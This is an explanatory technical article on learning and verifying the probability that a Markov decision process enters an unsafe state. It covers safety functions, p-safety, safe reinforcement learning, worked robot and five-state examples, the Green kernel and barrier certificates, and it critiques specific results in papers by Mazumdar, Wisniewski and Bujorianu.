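# Learning and verifying the safety of Markov decision processes: safety functions, p-safety and online estimation

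## Markov decision processes and the safety question

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves in discrete steps, where the next state is random and its probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Engineers use MDPs to describe robots, vehicles, power plants and other machines whose behavior is partly random. Usually some of the states are harmful, and operators want to know how likely the machine is to enter one before it finishes its job. The safety function gives that probability for every starting state. It can be computed from a complete model of the system. If no complete model is available, an algorithm has to learn the function from experience, which may include the accidents the function is meant to predict. Since 2023, the control theory researchers Abhijit Mazumdar, Rafal Wisniewski and Manuela Bujorianu have worked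 on learning the safety function while keeping the risk during learning below a chosen limit, p.

### A robot on a landing

A small delivery robot on the upper floor of an office has to drive past an open staircase to reach its charging dock. The state is the robot's position, one of a few dozen floor cells. The actions are the commands available in each cell: drive north, south, east or west. The transition probability P(x, a, y) is the probability that action a in state x leads to state y. The outcome is uncertain because wheels slip and floors are sometimes wet. "Markov" means that the robot's route to a cell doesn't affect what happens next. If it does, say because hot motors respond more slowly, the state must also include the motor temperature.

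A policy gives the probability π(a | x) of choosing each action a in each state x. If the same action is always chosen in a given state, that action has probability 1. An episode is one run of the process from its starting state to its end.

Policies of this kind are stationary, meaning they use the same probabilities at every visit to a state. A policy may also depend on the history of the run, and sometimes this helps a great deal. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a three-state example, which can be applied to the robot. Suppose the robot is in a cell with two actions. One action waits. The other leaves the robot in place with probability 90%, takes it to the dock with probability 9%, and sends it down the stairs with probability 1%. A stationary policy that ever uses the second action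 will keep using it until the robot docks or falls, so the robot falls with probability 10%, however rarely the policy tries. If the limit on falls is 9%, the only permitted stationary policy waits forever and never docks. A history-dependent policy can instead choose at random at the start, either to keep trying, with probability 0.9, or to wait forever. This policy falls with probability 9% and docks with probability 81%. With other numbers, the gap in docking probability can be made arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points. The example depends on the waiting action, and Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu exclude such actions by assumption.

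### Where an episode ends

To pose the safety question, the designer first divides the states into three sets. The forbidden set U holds the unsafe states, here the stairwell. The goal set E holds the states where the task ends well, here the dock. The remaining states form the living set H. The names vary between papers. E is often called the target set, and U the avoid set or constraint set. Some of the work discussed below confusingly calls H the taboo set, although none of its states are forbidden. Problems of this form are called reach-avoid problems.

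The hitting time of a set is the first time step at which the process enters it, or infinity if it never does. The hitting times of the forbidden set and the goal set are τ_U and τ_E. The stopping time τ is the smaller of the two, and it determines when we know whether the run was safe. τ is random because two runs of the same policy from the same cell can take different numbers of steps.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) explain why they want a stopping time instead of a fixed number of steps or no limit, although either would look simpler. If the robot had no dock and patrolled the landing for ever, with a 1% risk of falling at each step, the probability that it had fallen would be 63% by step 100 and above 99% by step 500. A limit on the risk at each step therefore ensures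 very little about the safety of the whole run. Ending the episode when the robot reaches a goal stops the risk from accumulating further. Their proof that a fall eventually becomes certain assumes a constant risk per step, and the result would not hold if the risk shrank fast enough. However, a constant risk is realistic for a machine that repeats the same movements on the same floor.

This works only if episodes end. The 2024 paper assumes that under every policy the process reaches U or E in finite time with probability one, and restates this as every episode ending within some fixed number of steps. The restatement is stronger than the original. If the robot's wheels spin on the spot in one attempt out of ten, the chance that it is still in the same cell after n attempts is 0.1 to the power n, which shrinks but never reaches zero. The robot therefore leaves the cell with probability one,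 but no fixed number of steps guarantees it. Requiring this of every policy is also demanding. A policy that shuttles the robot between two cells forever breaks the assumption, and so does any command to wait. A designer can restore the assumption by counting a flat battery as an ending, but must then decide whether to group it with reaching the dock or with falling down the stairs.

Papers also differ on what happens after the process enters an unsafe state. In the 2024 paper, both U and E are terminal, so the process stops in either. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization*, make only the goal terminal and allow the process to leave U, as when a robot strays into a danger zone and drives back out. Safety still depends on the first entry into U. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement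 Learning Generalization* (2026) ends any run that enters an unsafe state and counts it as a failure.

### The verification question

Verification determines how likely the process is, under a given policy, to enter the forbidden set U before the set E, meaning that the hitting time τ_U is smaller than τ_E. The safety function S gives this probability for each starting state. Despite the name, a higher value of S means more danger.

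Suppose the robot's shortest route runs through three cells along the top of the stairs, and each move out of such a cell ends in the stairwell with probability 2% and otherwise goes as planned. The robot gets past all three with probability 0.98³, or about 94.1%, so this policy carries a risk of about 5.9%. A detour along the far wall passes only one such cell and carries a risk of 2%. If the owner sets p at 5%, only the detour is acceptable. A state, or a policy from a stated starting state, is p-safe if the safety function at that state is at most p.

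The arithmetic is easy because the example gives the slip probability and the route has no loops. In real problems, the probabilities are unknown, the routes have loops, or both.

### Never, or rarely enough

In much of control engineering, the question is instead whether the robot can be made never to fall. Worst-case analysis assumes that an opponent picks the most harmful disturbance from a bounded set. A state is safe if the controller can keep out of U whatever the opponent does. Planning has a version of this with no disturbance model. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) considers problems that list the possible successor states for each state and action, but not how often each occurs. Such a list does not distinguish a fall that happens once in a million attempts from one that happens every second time.

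This is the right standard where a single failure would be a disaster, and Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue for it in autonomous driving, energy grids and robots that work beside people. But the guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, and the disturbances must be bounded. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, point out that worst-case methods cannot handle a Gaussian disturbance, the usual model of random noise, because it has no largest value. When the noise is random but bounded, these methods tend to classify as unsafe some states from which the task nearly always succeeds. If the robot could slip half a metre, worst-case analysis rules out the whole strip along the stairs, even if a slip of that size would take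 a thousand unlucky jolts in a row.

Probabilistic safety allows some risk but limits it. It distinguishes a cell with a 0.1% risk from one with a 40% risk, although both would fail the worst-case test. However, a p-safe policy sometimes fails, and someone has to choose p and justify the choice. The term "provably safe" can mislead because papers use it differently. Krasowski and colleagues reserve it for methods with hard guarantees and put probabilistic methods in a separate class, whereas the 2026 paper by Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu uses it in its title for a probabilistic guarantee.

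### What the algorithm has to work with

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm improves its estimates or its policy by acting and observing the results. Whether a method suits the robot on the landing depends on whether it builds a model, when it collects its data and which policy selects the actions.

A model-based method uses the transition probabilities, which are either given or estimated first. A model-free method computes its answer directly from experience, without estimating them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* draws the distinction this way, but usage is loose. The 2024 paper on safe policy learning calls its setting model-free because the algorithm is not given a model, yet the algorithm estimates transition probabilities from counts and computes a policy from them. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly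 lists the algorithm among model-based methods, which seems the better description.

Offline learning uses a fixed set of past data, while online learning collects data as it goes, and what the algorithm has learned so far can influence what the robot does next. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats these as two problem settings, each with both model-based and model-free algorithms. Only online learning puts the robot in new danger, because each data point requires another real move.

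On-policy learning evaluates the same policy that controls the robot. Off-policy learning evaluates the policy under test with data from another policy, called the behaviour policy. (Textbooks call the policy under test the "target policy", a term unrelated to the target set.) On-policy learning is usually the natural choice in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Fontanari and colleagues, for example, run the given policy from random starting states. On a real landing, measuring how often a policy falls down the stairs this way means letting the robot fall. Off-policy learning can avoid this by letting a cautious policy control the robot while the data are collected.

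In each state, the behaviour policy must have a positive probability of taking any action that the policy under test might take. The lecture notes *Off-Policy Learning* call this condition coverage. A robot that keeps to the far wall, for example, produces no data about the top of the stairs. The behaviour policy therefore has to try actions that may be unsafe, but rarely enough to stay within p. This conflict causes most of the difficulty in learning about safety while acting safely.

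### Learning from the next step

A value function predicts what will follow from each state under a given policy, usually the total future reward. The safety function is also a value function if entering U has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. The expected cost of an episode that stops on reaching U or E is then the probability of entering U, so methods for estimating value functions can also estimate the safety function.

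The simplest way to estimate the risk in a cell is to run many episodes from it and count the falls. Temporal-difference learning updates its estimates during each episode. Its one-step form, TD(0), corrects the estimate for a state using the estimate for the next one. If the estimated risk is 10% in one cell and 30% in the cell beside it, and the robot drives from the first to the second, the algorithm moves the first estimate part of the way towards 30%, perhaps to 12%. The risk is fixed at 1 at the stairwell and 0 at the dock, and over many episodes these values spread backwards, cell by cell, through the living set. Fontanari and colleagues use the same scheme but swap the two fixed values, because their function is the probability of reaching the goal first.

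Here, too, it matters that episodes end. If two cells lead only to each other, an estimate of 20% in both is consistent, and so is 70% in both, because neither cell leads to a state with a fixed value. Fontanari and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the process reaches one of the two sets with probability one. They need this only for the single policy they evaluate, so their assumption is considerably weaker than the corresponding one in the 2024 paper, which covers every policy.

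### The papers of Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu

Mazumdar and Wisniewski work in the Section of Automation and Control at Aalborg University in Denmark. Bujorianu was at University College London when the group wrote its 2024 paper on policy learning, and the 2026 paper lists her at Aalborg as well. The concept of p-safety is older than their joint work. Wisniewski and Bujorianu introduced it in 2017 for stochastic hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, and had extended it to MDPs with a known model by 2023. The learning papers then followed in this order:

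- In 2023, *Online Learning of Safety Function for Markov Decision Processes*, at the European Control Conference, showed how to learn the safety function of a policy when part of the model is known.
- In 2024, at the same conference, *Online Model-Free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation* (a preprint from December 2023) did without that partial model: a safe baseline policy collects the data, and off-policy TD(0) estimates the safety function of the policy under test.
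- Later in 2024, at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, Mazumdar and colleagues moved from checking a given policy to learning the best one, with a limit of p on the risk in every episode.
- In January 2026, in a preprint submitted to the journal *Automatica*, Mazumdar and colleagues added bounds on regret, the total performance lost while learning, and entropy regularization, an extra term that favours more varied actions and steadies the policy from one episode to the next.

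## The safety function and p-safety

In symbols, the safety function of a fixed policy at a living state x is

S(x) = P(τ_U < τ_E | X₀ = x)

Here X₀ is the state at time 0. If every run ends, the probability of reaching the goal first is 1 − S(x). Otherwise 1 − S(x) also includes the probability of runs that never end, so a robot that waits in a corner forever has a safety function of 0 even though it never docks. S also ignores anything that happens after the process reaches the goal. Omidi and colleagues limit the probability of visiting an unsafe state at any time in the run, which agrees with S only if the process cannot become unsafe after reaching the goal.

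This definition has two equivalent step-by-step forms, a sum of one-step risks and a recursion that links each state to its neighbours.

### A sum of one-step risks

The one-step risk κ(x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads straight into U. Mazumdar and colleagues write the safety function as the expected sum of these risks up to the stopping time τ:

S(x) = E[κ(X₀, A₀) + κ(X₁, A₁) + … + κ(X_{τ−1}, A_{τ−1}) | X₀ = x]

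The derivation splits the event of entering U first according to the step at which it happens. No run enters at two different steps, because the count stops at the first entry, so the probabilities for the individual steps add up to S(x). The probability of entering at step t + 1 is the probability that the run is still going at time t, multiplied by the average one-step risk among the runs still going. Adding these products over all t gives the formula.

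On the robot's short route along the stairs, the first of the three risky cells contributes 2%. Only 98% of runs reach the second cell, so it contributes 1.96%, and the third contributes 1.92%. The three contributions add up to the 5.9% found earlier.

Along a single run, the sum of one-step risks can exceed 1. For a robot that survives 60 cells, each with a risk of 0.02, the sum is 1.2. But only about 30% of runs get that far, and the average sum over all runs is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.7.

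The expected sum of the κ terms never exceeds 1, even without a discount factor. The safety function is also the value function for a cost of 1 on entering U, because κ is the probability of incurring that cost at the next step. The process incurs the cost at most once before stopping, so the expected total is the probability of entering U. *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation* (2023) also gives this cost-based form, which suits learning because an algorithm can observe the cost without knowing κ.

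The argument fails if the sum continues past the first entry into U. In the 2026 setting, the process can leave U and return, so Mazumdar and colleagues end the safety sum at the first entry, while the running cost accumulates until the process reaches the goal. Suppose a robot enters U twice in 40% of runs and never in the others. Its safety function is 0.4, but a sum that continued to the goal would give the expected number of entries, 0.8.

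Many constrained MDPs, which limit some expected cost, use a count of this kind. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), for example, gives each state a cost of 0 or 1 and limits the expected total. The expected undiscounted count of unsafe visits is at least the probability of one or more such visits. Limiting the expected count to p therefore ensures p-safety, but it may rule out some p-safe policies.

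Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, group the same sum by state instead of by time. They multiply each living state's expected number of visits before stopping by its average one-step risk under the policy, then add the products. This makes it easy to see where the danger comes from, since a state contributes more the more often the process visits it and the riskier each visit is.

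### A recursion between neighbouring states

The recursion comes from looking only at the first step. The first action may lead straight into U, straight to the goal, or to another living state y. From y, the probability of entering U first is S(y), and the Markov property ensures that the route to y makes no difference. Hence

S(x) = Σ_a π(a | x) [κ(x, a) + Σ_{y in H} P(x, a, y) S(y)]

The inner sum covers only living states. Mazumdar and colleagues omit this restriction in their 2024 and 2026 papers, so the result depends on the value of S inside U. The natural value is 1, because a run that starts in U has already entered it, but then the formula counts each entry twice, once in κ and once in the inner sum. There are two ways to avoid this. One, used by the algorithm in *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation*, is to set S to 0 on both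 U and E and keep κ. The other is to set S to 1 on U and 0 on E, drop κ, and sum over all states. *Safe Dynamic Programming* contains both versions, each with the appropriate sum.

The expectation and the sum commute even for a random stopping time, because one-step risks are never negative. In the 2024 paper, Mazumdar and colleagues believe they do not, and so present the recursion as harder to prove for a random stopping time than for a fixed number of steps. The recursion is correct once the inner sum is restricted to living states.

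The recursion gives one linear equation for each living state. Wisniewski and Bujorianu show that these equations have exactly one solution if the process is certain to leave the living set under the given policy. Otherwise, they can have infinitely many, as in the earlier case of two cells that lead only to each other.

### A five-state example

Mazumdar and colleagues test their 2024 algorithm on an MDP small enough to solve by hand. States 1, 2 and 3 are living states, state 4 is forbidden and state 5 is the goal. Runs start in state 1, and there are two actions:

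| State | Action 1 leads to | Action 2 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | state 2 (90%) or state 3 (10%) | state 2 (10%) or state 3 (90%) |
| 2 | state 4 (80%) or state 5 (20%) | state 3 (20%) or state 5 (80%) |
| 3 | state 4 (80%) or state 5 (20%) | state 5 (100%) |

Action 1 is dangerous in states 2 and 3, while action 2 never leads directly to the forbidden state. No run visits the same state twice, so the recursion can start at state 3 and work backwards.

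Take first a cautious policy, the baseline policy for this example. In states 2 and 3 it chooses action 2 with probability 0.9, and in state 1 it chooses each action with probability 0.5. The recursion gives:

- S(3) = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- S(2) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.0944
- S(1) = 0.5 × 0.0944 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.0872

States 2 and 3 are equally likely in the last line because each action is equally likely. Summing the one-step risks gives the same answer. A run visits state 2 with probability 0.5 and state 3 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.59. The average one-step risk is 0.08 in both states, so the total is 0.08 × (0.5 + 0.59) = 0.0872.

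In 2026, Mazumdar and colleagues reused the example with the same transition probabilities and cautious policy, but reported S(1) = 0.116. The recursion would give exactly this value if action 2 in state 2 led to state 3 every time instead of one time in five, so they probably made a calculation error. The policy is well within their limit of p = 0.5 either way.

The second policy pursues reward. In the 2024 version, action 1 in state 3 earns a reward of 4 and action 2 earns only 1, so the dangerous action is tempting. The linear program that Mazumdar and colleagues use to find the best policy for p = 0.5 always selects action 1 in state 3 and action 2 in state 2. In state 1 it selects action 1 with probability 0.4609375. Under this policy, S(3) = 0.8 and S(2) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. From state 1, the process moves to state 2 with probability 0.46875 and to state 3 with probability 0.53125, so

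S(1) = 0.46875 × 0.16 + 0.53125 × 0.8 = 0.075 + 0.425 = 0.5

The odd-looking probability in state 1 is the one that uses up the whole risk allowance.

### Safe from one state or from every state

With p = 0.5, the reward-seeking policy is p-safe at state 1 but not at state 3. About 62.5% of runs from state 1 pass through state 3, where the chance of entering the forbidden state is 80%. The other 37.5% reach the goal from state 2, so the overall chance of entering the forbidden state is 50%.

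Whether this counts as a safe policy depends on the paper. In their 2024 and 2026 papers on policy learning, Mazumdar and colleagues impose the limit only at the given initial state. *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation* defines safety for a whole policy more strictly, requiring S to be at most p at every living state. In *Safe Dynamic Programming*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu also impose the limit at every living state. They define the safety function of a set of possible starting states as the largest value in the set, so a designer can also impose the limit on only some of the living states. The cautious policy is safe under all these definitions because its highest value is 0.0944. The reward-seeking policy is safe only if the limit applies to state 1 alone.

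In this example, a policy that keeps S(3) at or below 0.5 may choose action 1 in state 3 with probability at most 0.625. This stricter requirement lowers the best expected total reward by only 5%, from 3.97 to about 3.77.

A limit at the initial state is enough if the owner cares only about the share of runs that end badly. But an operator who checks on the robot in state 3 finds an 80% risk, even though action 2 would take it to the goal with certainty. The same limit would have ruled out the policy if the run had started there. In 2024, Mazumdar and colleagues allowed for this by letting the policy depend on the initial state. They also pointed out that constrained MDPs violate the principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the process has reached. The stricter requirement is therefore better for a machine that people may stop and restart,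 or start from an unusual place.

Judging states separately goes back to earlier work on p-safety. In *Safety of stochastic systems*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021) use p-safety to classify initial states and compare this to hazard identification, the first step of a risk assessment. The hazards are the initial states from which the probability of reaching an unsafe region exceeds p. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) applies a threshold to the same kind of probability, but uses its lowest value over all policies. The states that pass form the largest set from which some policy can keep the risk within the limit. Confusingly, that paper calls the set of unsafe states the "target set".

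### When the starting state is random

Sometimes the starting state varies from run to run, and the designer knows only its distribution. For this case, *Safety of stochastic systems* introduces weak p-safety. In an MDP with initial distribution μ, the condition is that the average of S over the starting states is at most p:

Σ_x μ(x) S(x) ≤ p

Wisniewski et al. (2020) already distinguished strong from weak p-safety on this basis in *p-Safe analysis of stochastic hybrid processes*. A limit at a single initial state is the special case in which μ puts all its weight on that state.

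Suppose the five-state process starts in state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Under the reward-seeking policy, the average risk is (0.5 + 0.16 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.487. The policy is therefore weakly p-safe for p = 0.5, even though a third of the runs start in state 3, where the risk is 0.8. This result depends on the starting distribution μ being correct. If half the runs start in state 1 and half in state 3, the average risk rises to 0.65 and the policy is no longer weakly p-safe. If a policy is p-safe at every living state, its average risk can't exceed p for any choice of μ.

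### Limits at each instant

Another approach is to limit the probability of being in an unsafe state at each time step. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, give the example of autonomous vehicles searching a disaster area. Vehicles should not visit certain regions often, so the probability of finding a vehicle there must always stay below a set bound. *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) covers similar limits for processes that run forever, and reduces them to conditions on the initial distribution.

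These limits suit regions that vehicles can enter and leave, where the concern is how often they are there. They give much weaker control over whether a vehicle ever enters. In the five-state example, suppose the process left state 4 for the goal after one step. Under the reward-seeking policy, the probability of being in state 4 would be 0.425 at step 2 and 0.075 at step 3. Both values satisfy a limit of 0.45 per step, yet half of all runs would visit the state. Over N steps, the probability of at least one visit can be as high as N times the limit per step. To guarantee a total risk of at most p, the designer would have to set the limit per step to p/N.

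Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim. For a process with a terminal unsafe set U and no goal, they state as a lemma that, under a limit of this kind, the process will visit an unsafe state with probability 1. As stated, the lemma is false. A process that enters a terminal set stays there, so the probability of being in U at time t is the probability of having entered U by time t, which never decreases. *EigenSafe* (2025) uses the equivalent fact that the probability of not having failed never increases. If the probability of being in U is at most d at every time step, the probability of ever entering U is therefore also at most d. If the limit applies at only one time step, it does not restrict the probability of entering U later.

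The proof goes wrong by using b for two different quantities. It introduces b as the probability of being in U at time t, but then treats it as the hazard, the probability of entering U at the next step if the process hasn't entered it yet. It also assumes the hazard is the same at every step. The probability of entering at exactly step t is then (1 − b)^(t−1) × b, and these probabilities add up to 1.

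The calculation is right for a constant hazard, but a hazard can stay within a limit without being constant. Suppose the limit is 1% and the hazard starts at 1% and halves at each step. The hazards add up to 2%, so the probability of ever entering U is at most 2%. For hazards below 1, entry is certain exactly when their sum is infinite. Even then, it may take too long to matter in practice. With a hazard of 1% divided by t at step t, entry is certain in the long run, but it would take around 10³⁰ steps for the probability of having entered U to reach one half.

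Hazards with a finite sum can arise in practice. If the robot passes the stairs once and then patrols a closed back room, its hazard drops to zero and stays there. With finitely many states, a stationary policy and no goal, the process is certain to enter U from every living state if it can always still reach U. A robot that patrols the landing forever meets this condition, so the lemma's conclusion is right for the case that motivates it. The lemma should assume that U always remains reachable, which a limit at each instant doesn't imply.

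### Discounted limits

Many methods for constrained MDPs discount future costs, multiplying a cost at time t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Discounting is mathematically convenient because it keeps the total cost finite even if runs never end, but it makes late accidents count for less. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the 2024 algorithm of Mazumdar and colleagues from earlier linear-programming methods by its undiscounted safety limit.

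If an entry into U at step t + 1 has a cost of γ^t, the expected cost equals S only when γ is 1. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 100 has a cost of about 0.37, so a policy that always falls at step 100 would satisfy a limit of 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the same fall has a cost of about 0.00003. Discounting understates the risk less in short runs. In the five-state example, the reward-seeking policy has a discounted cost of 0.443 with γ = 0.9, and its true risk is 0.5.

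The discounted cost can be interpreted as the safety function of a modified process that stops harmlessly with probability 1 − γ after each step that doesn't end the run. This is reasonable if the real machine might be switched off with that probability after each step. Otherwise the discounted cost understates the risk. A designer can correct for this if all runs end within T steps, because the true risk is then at most the discounted cost divided by γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, a discounted limit of 0.37p ensures p-safety. If runs have no maximum length, no positive discounted limit ensures p-safety for every process, because a process in which an accident is certain can still meet the limit if the accident comes late enough.

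## Computing and bounding the safety function from a known model

If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can calculate the safety function without any real accidents. For a fixed policy, it solves a system of linear equations, one for each living state. To find the best p-safe policy, it solves a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. These calculations require finitely many states. When the states are continuous, such as a robot's exact position and speed, practical methods usually give bounds on the safety function instead. Wisniewski and Bujorianu began with continuous processes and turned to MDPs last, so the finite methods have names from the mathematics of heat and electricity.

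### From hybrid systems to decision processes

In *Different Approaches on Stochastic Reachability as an Optimal Stopping Problem*, Bujorianu treats the probability of reaching a set U as the value of an optimal stopping problem. An observer watches a random process and may stop it at any time to collect a reward. If the reward is 1 in U and 0 elsewhere, the observer should stop on entering U, and the expected reward is the probability of ever reaching U.

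The 2017 paper on p-safety and a 2019 sequel used potential theory, which describes hitting probabilities as well as steady temperatures and electric potentials. It mainly gave Wisniewski and Bujorianu short proofs about barrier certificates, which are explained below.

In 2020, Wisniewski et al., working with Christoffer Sloth, turned the definition into a numerical method. They ask whether a process hits U before it leaves a working region and before a time limit, so leaving the region replaces reaching the goal. Their main application is a process that moves deterministically between random jumps, such as a machine that runs predictably until a component fails. They suggest choosing p by defining risk as p times the price of the machine. An owner willing to accept an expected loss of £1,000 on a £100,000 robot would set p at 1%.

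The unknowns in the method are measures that describe where the process starts, spends its time and ends. The computer approximates each measure by its moments, the averages of powers and products of the state variables. The exact solution gives a weakly p-safe set that contains every p-safe state but may also contain others, so membership doesn't prove that a state is p-safe. The method suits systems with few variables, because the number of moments grows quickly as variables are added. Up to degree 10, there are 1,001 moments for four variables and 184,756 for ten.

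*Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains* (Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris, 2021) gave several ways to compute p-safety for processes with discrete steps and no choice of action. *Safety of stochastic systems* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) covered a general class of Markov processes and reduced the problem to checking that certain polynomials are never negative. One way to prove this is to write each polynomial as a sum of squares.

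The last step was to let the designer choose the actions. The preprint *Safe Dynamic Programming* did this in 2021, and Wisniewski and Bujorianu addressed the same problem in a 2023 journal paper, *Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Markov Decision Processes*. Besides assessing how dangerous a given policy is, both papers look for the policy with the lowest cost among those that are safe enough.

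### Fixed values and averages

If the edges of a metal plate are held at fixed temperatures, the temperature inside settles so that each point has the average temperature of its surroundings. Finding the temperatures inside from those at the edge is called the Dirichlet problem. The safety function solves a version of it. Let P_π(x, y) be the probability of moving from x to y under policy π. Then

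- S(x) = 1 for x in U
- S(x) = 0 for x in E
- S(x) = Σ_y P_π(x, y) S(y) for x in H

To solve this with matrices, let Q be the part of the transition matrix that covers moves between living states, and let κ_π be the column of average one-step risks under the policy. The third condition becomes S = QS + κ_π on the living states, which gives

S = (I − Q)⁻¹ κ_π

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists if the process is certain to leave the living set, and it equals I + Q + Q² + Q³ and so on. The entry of Qᵗ in row x and column y is the probability that a run from x is in y at time t and has not yet ended. Adding over all t gives the expected number of visits to y. This matrix of expected visits is called the Green kernel, G.

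For the cautious policy in the five-state example, half the runs go from state 1 to state 2 and half to state 3. From state 2, the process moves to state 3 with probability 0.18. The Green kernel is therefore

| Start | Visits to state 1 | Visits to state 2 | Visits to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The one-step risks are 0, 0.08 and 0.08. Multiplying each row by these risks gives 0.0872, 0.0944 and 0.08, the same values found earlier by working backwards.

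The matrix form is more useful when routes have loops, because then there is no last state to start from. In the earlier example, the robot that keeps trying to dock stays in its cell with probability 90% at each step. It therefore spends an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps there, each with a 1% risk of falling, which gives the 10% found before.

A computer can also find S without the inverse by repeating the update S_{n+1} = QS_n + κ_π. In *Safe Dynamic Programming*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu prove that this converges to S from any starting values if the process is certain to leave H. If the starting values are 0, S_n is the probability of entering U within n steps, which never exceeds S. If they are 1 on the living states, S_n also includes the probability that the run has not ended after n steps, so it is never below S. The gap between the two is this added probability. The computer can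 stop when the gap is small enough, because the error in either value is no larger than the gap. For the looping robot, the gap falls below 1% after 44 steps.

### The evolution equation

The evolution equation links the start of a run, the states it visits and the state where it ends. Let γ(y) be the expected number of visits to living state y before the stopping time, starting from x. This is the row of the Green kernel for x. For any function f on the states, if the expected number of visits is finite,

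E[f(X_τ)] = f(x) + Σ_{y in H} γ(y) [Σ_z P_π(y, z) f(z) − f(y)]

The term in square brackets is the average change in f over one step from y. During a run, f goes from f(x) to f(X_τ), and the total change is the sum of the one-step changes. Averaging over runs and grouping the steps by state gives the equation.

Different choices of f give different facts about safety:

- If f is 1 on U and 0 elsewhere, the left side is S(x) and the bracket is the one-step risk at y. This is the sum of one-step risks from the previous section.
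- If f solves the Dirichlet problem, the bracket is zero at every living state. The left side is again the probability of ending in U, so f(x) = S(x).
- If f is 1 at a single living state z and 0 elsewhere, the left side is zero because runs end outside H. The equation then requires the expected visits to z to equal the expected arrivals there, counting the start as an arrival.

The formulas for expected visits in *Safe Dynamic Programming* sum the conditional probability that the run is still going given that the process is in y, when they should sum the joint probability of both. Under the cautious policy, a run can be in state 3 at step 1 or step 2, and it is still going in both cases. Each conditional probability is therefore 1, and the printed formula gives two expected visits instead of 0.59. The results that Wisniewski and Bujorianu derive use the correct joint probability.

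### Barrier certificates

Sometimes an exact value isn't needed, and an engineer only wants to show that S is at most p. A barrier certificate for a policy is a function B on the states that satisfies three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 on U.
- From every living state, B does not rise on average: Σ_y P_π(x, y) B(y) ≤ B(x).

Any such function is an upper bound on S. To prove this, suppose the process stops when it reaches U or E. The expected value of B along the run starts at B(x) and never rises. After n steps, B is at least 1 in the runs that have entered U and at least 0 in all the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of having entered U. This probability is therefore at most B(x) for every n, and it approaches S(x) as n grows, so S(x) ≤ B(x). *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025)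 credits a 2007 paper by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas with the result that barrier certificates imply safety.

For the cautious policy, try B = 0.1 on states 1, 2 and 3, B = 1 on the forbidden state 4 and B = 0 on the goal, state 5. The average value of B after one step is:

- from state 1: 0.1, because the next state is always 2 or 3
- from state 2: 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.74 × 0 = 0.098
- from state 3: 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0 = 0.08

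None of these exceeds 0.1, so the policy is p-safe at every living state for p = 0.1. The highest true value is 0.0944. A certificate with the same value c on all three living states gives a slightly looser bound, because state 2 requires 0.18c + 0.08 ≤ c, or c ≥ 0.0976. For the reward-seeking policy, the bound is much looser, because state 3 requires c ≥ 0.8 although the risk from state 1 is only 0.5. Tighter bounds need values that differ between states.

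S itself satisfies all three conditions and is the best possible certificate. The proof also works when some runs never end, whereas the linear equations do not. For example, if two cells lead only to each other, B = 0 is a valid certificate and gives the right answer.

Certificates can also be built by combining simpler functions. If two non-negative functions don't rise on average, neither does their sum or any positive multiple of them. Such functions form a cone, and Bujorianu and colleagues generate barrier certificates from a set of its extreme functions. When the set of living states is finite and the process is certain to leave it, the columns of the Green kernel are such functions. A weighted sum of these columns gives a certificate B if each state's column has a weight of at least the one-step risk in that state, and B is set to 1 on U and 0 on E. Weights equal to the one-step risks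 give S itself. In large systems, where finding a good B is the hard part, a candidate can also be fitted to data.

### The safest policy

Dynamic programming solves a decision problem by working backwards from the values of later states. To find the lowest possible risk S* in each state, it picks the action with the smallest total of immediate and later risk:

S*(x) = min_a [κ(x, a) + Σ_{y in H} P(x, a, y) S*(y)]

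The minimum is over single actions, because the average risk of a mixture of actions can't be lower than the risk of the safest action in it. In the five-state example, choosing action 2 in states 2 and 3 makes the risk zero. If S* at the initial state exceeds p, no policy is p-safe there, and the designer has to change the machine, the task or p.

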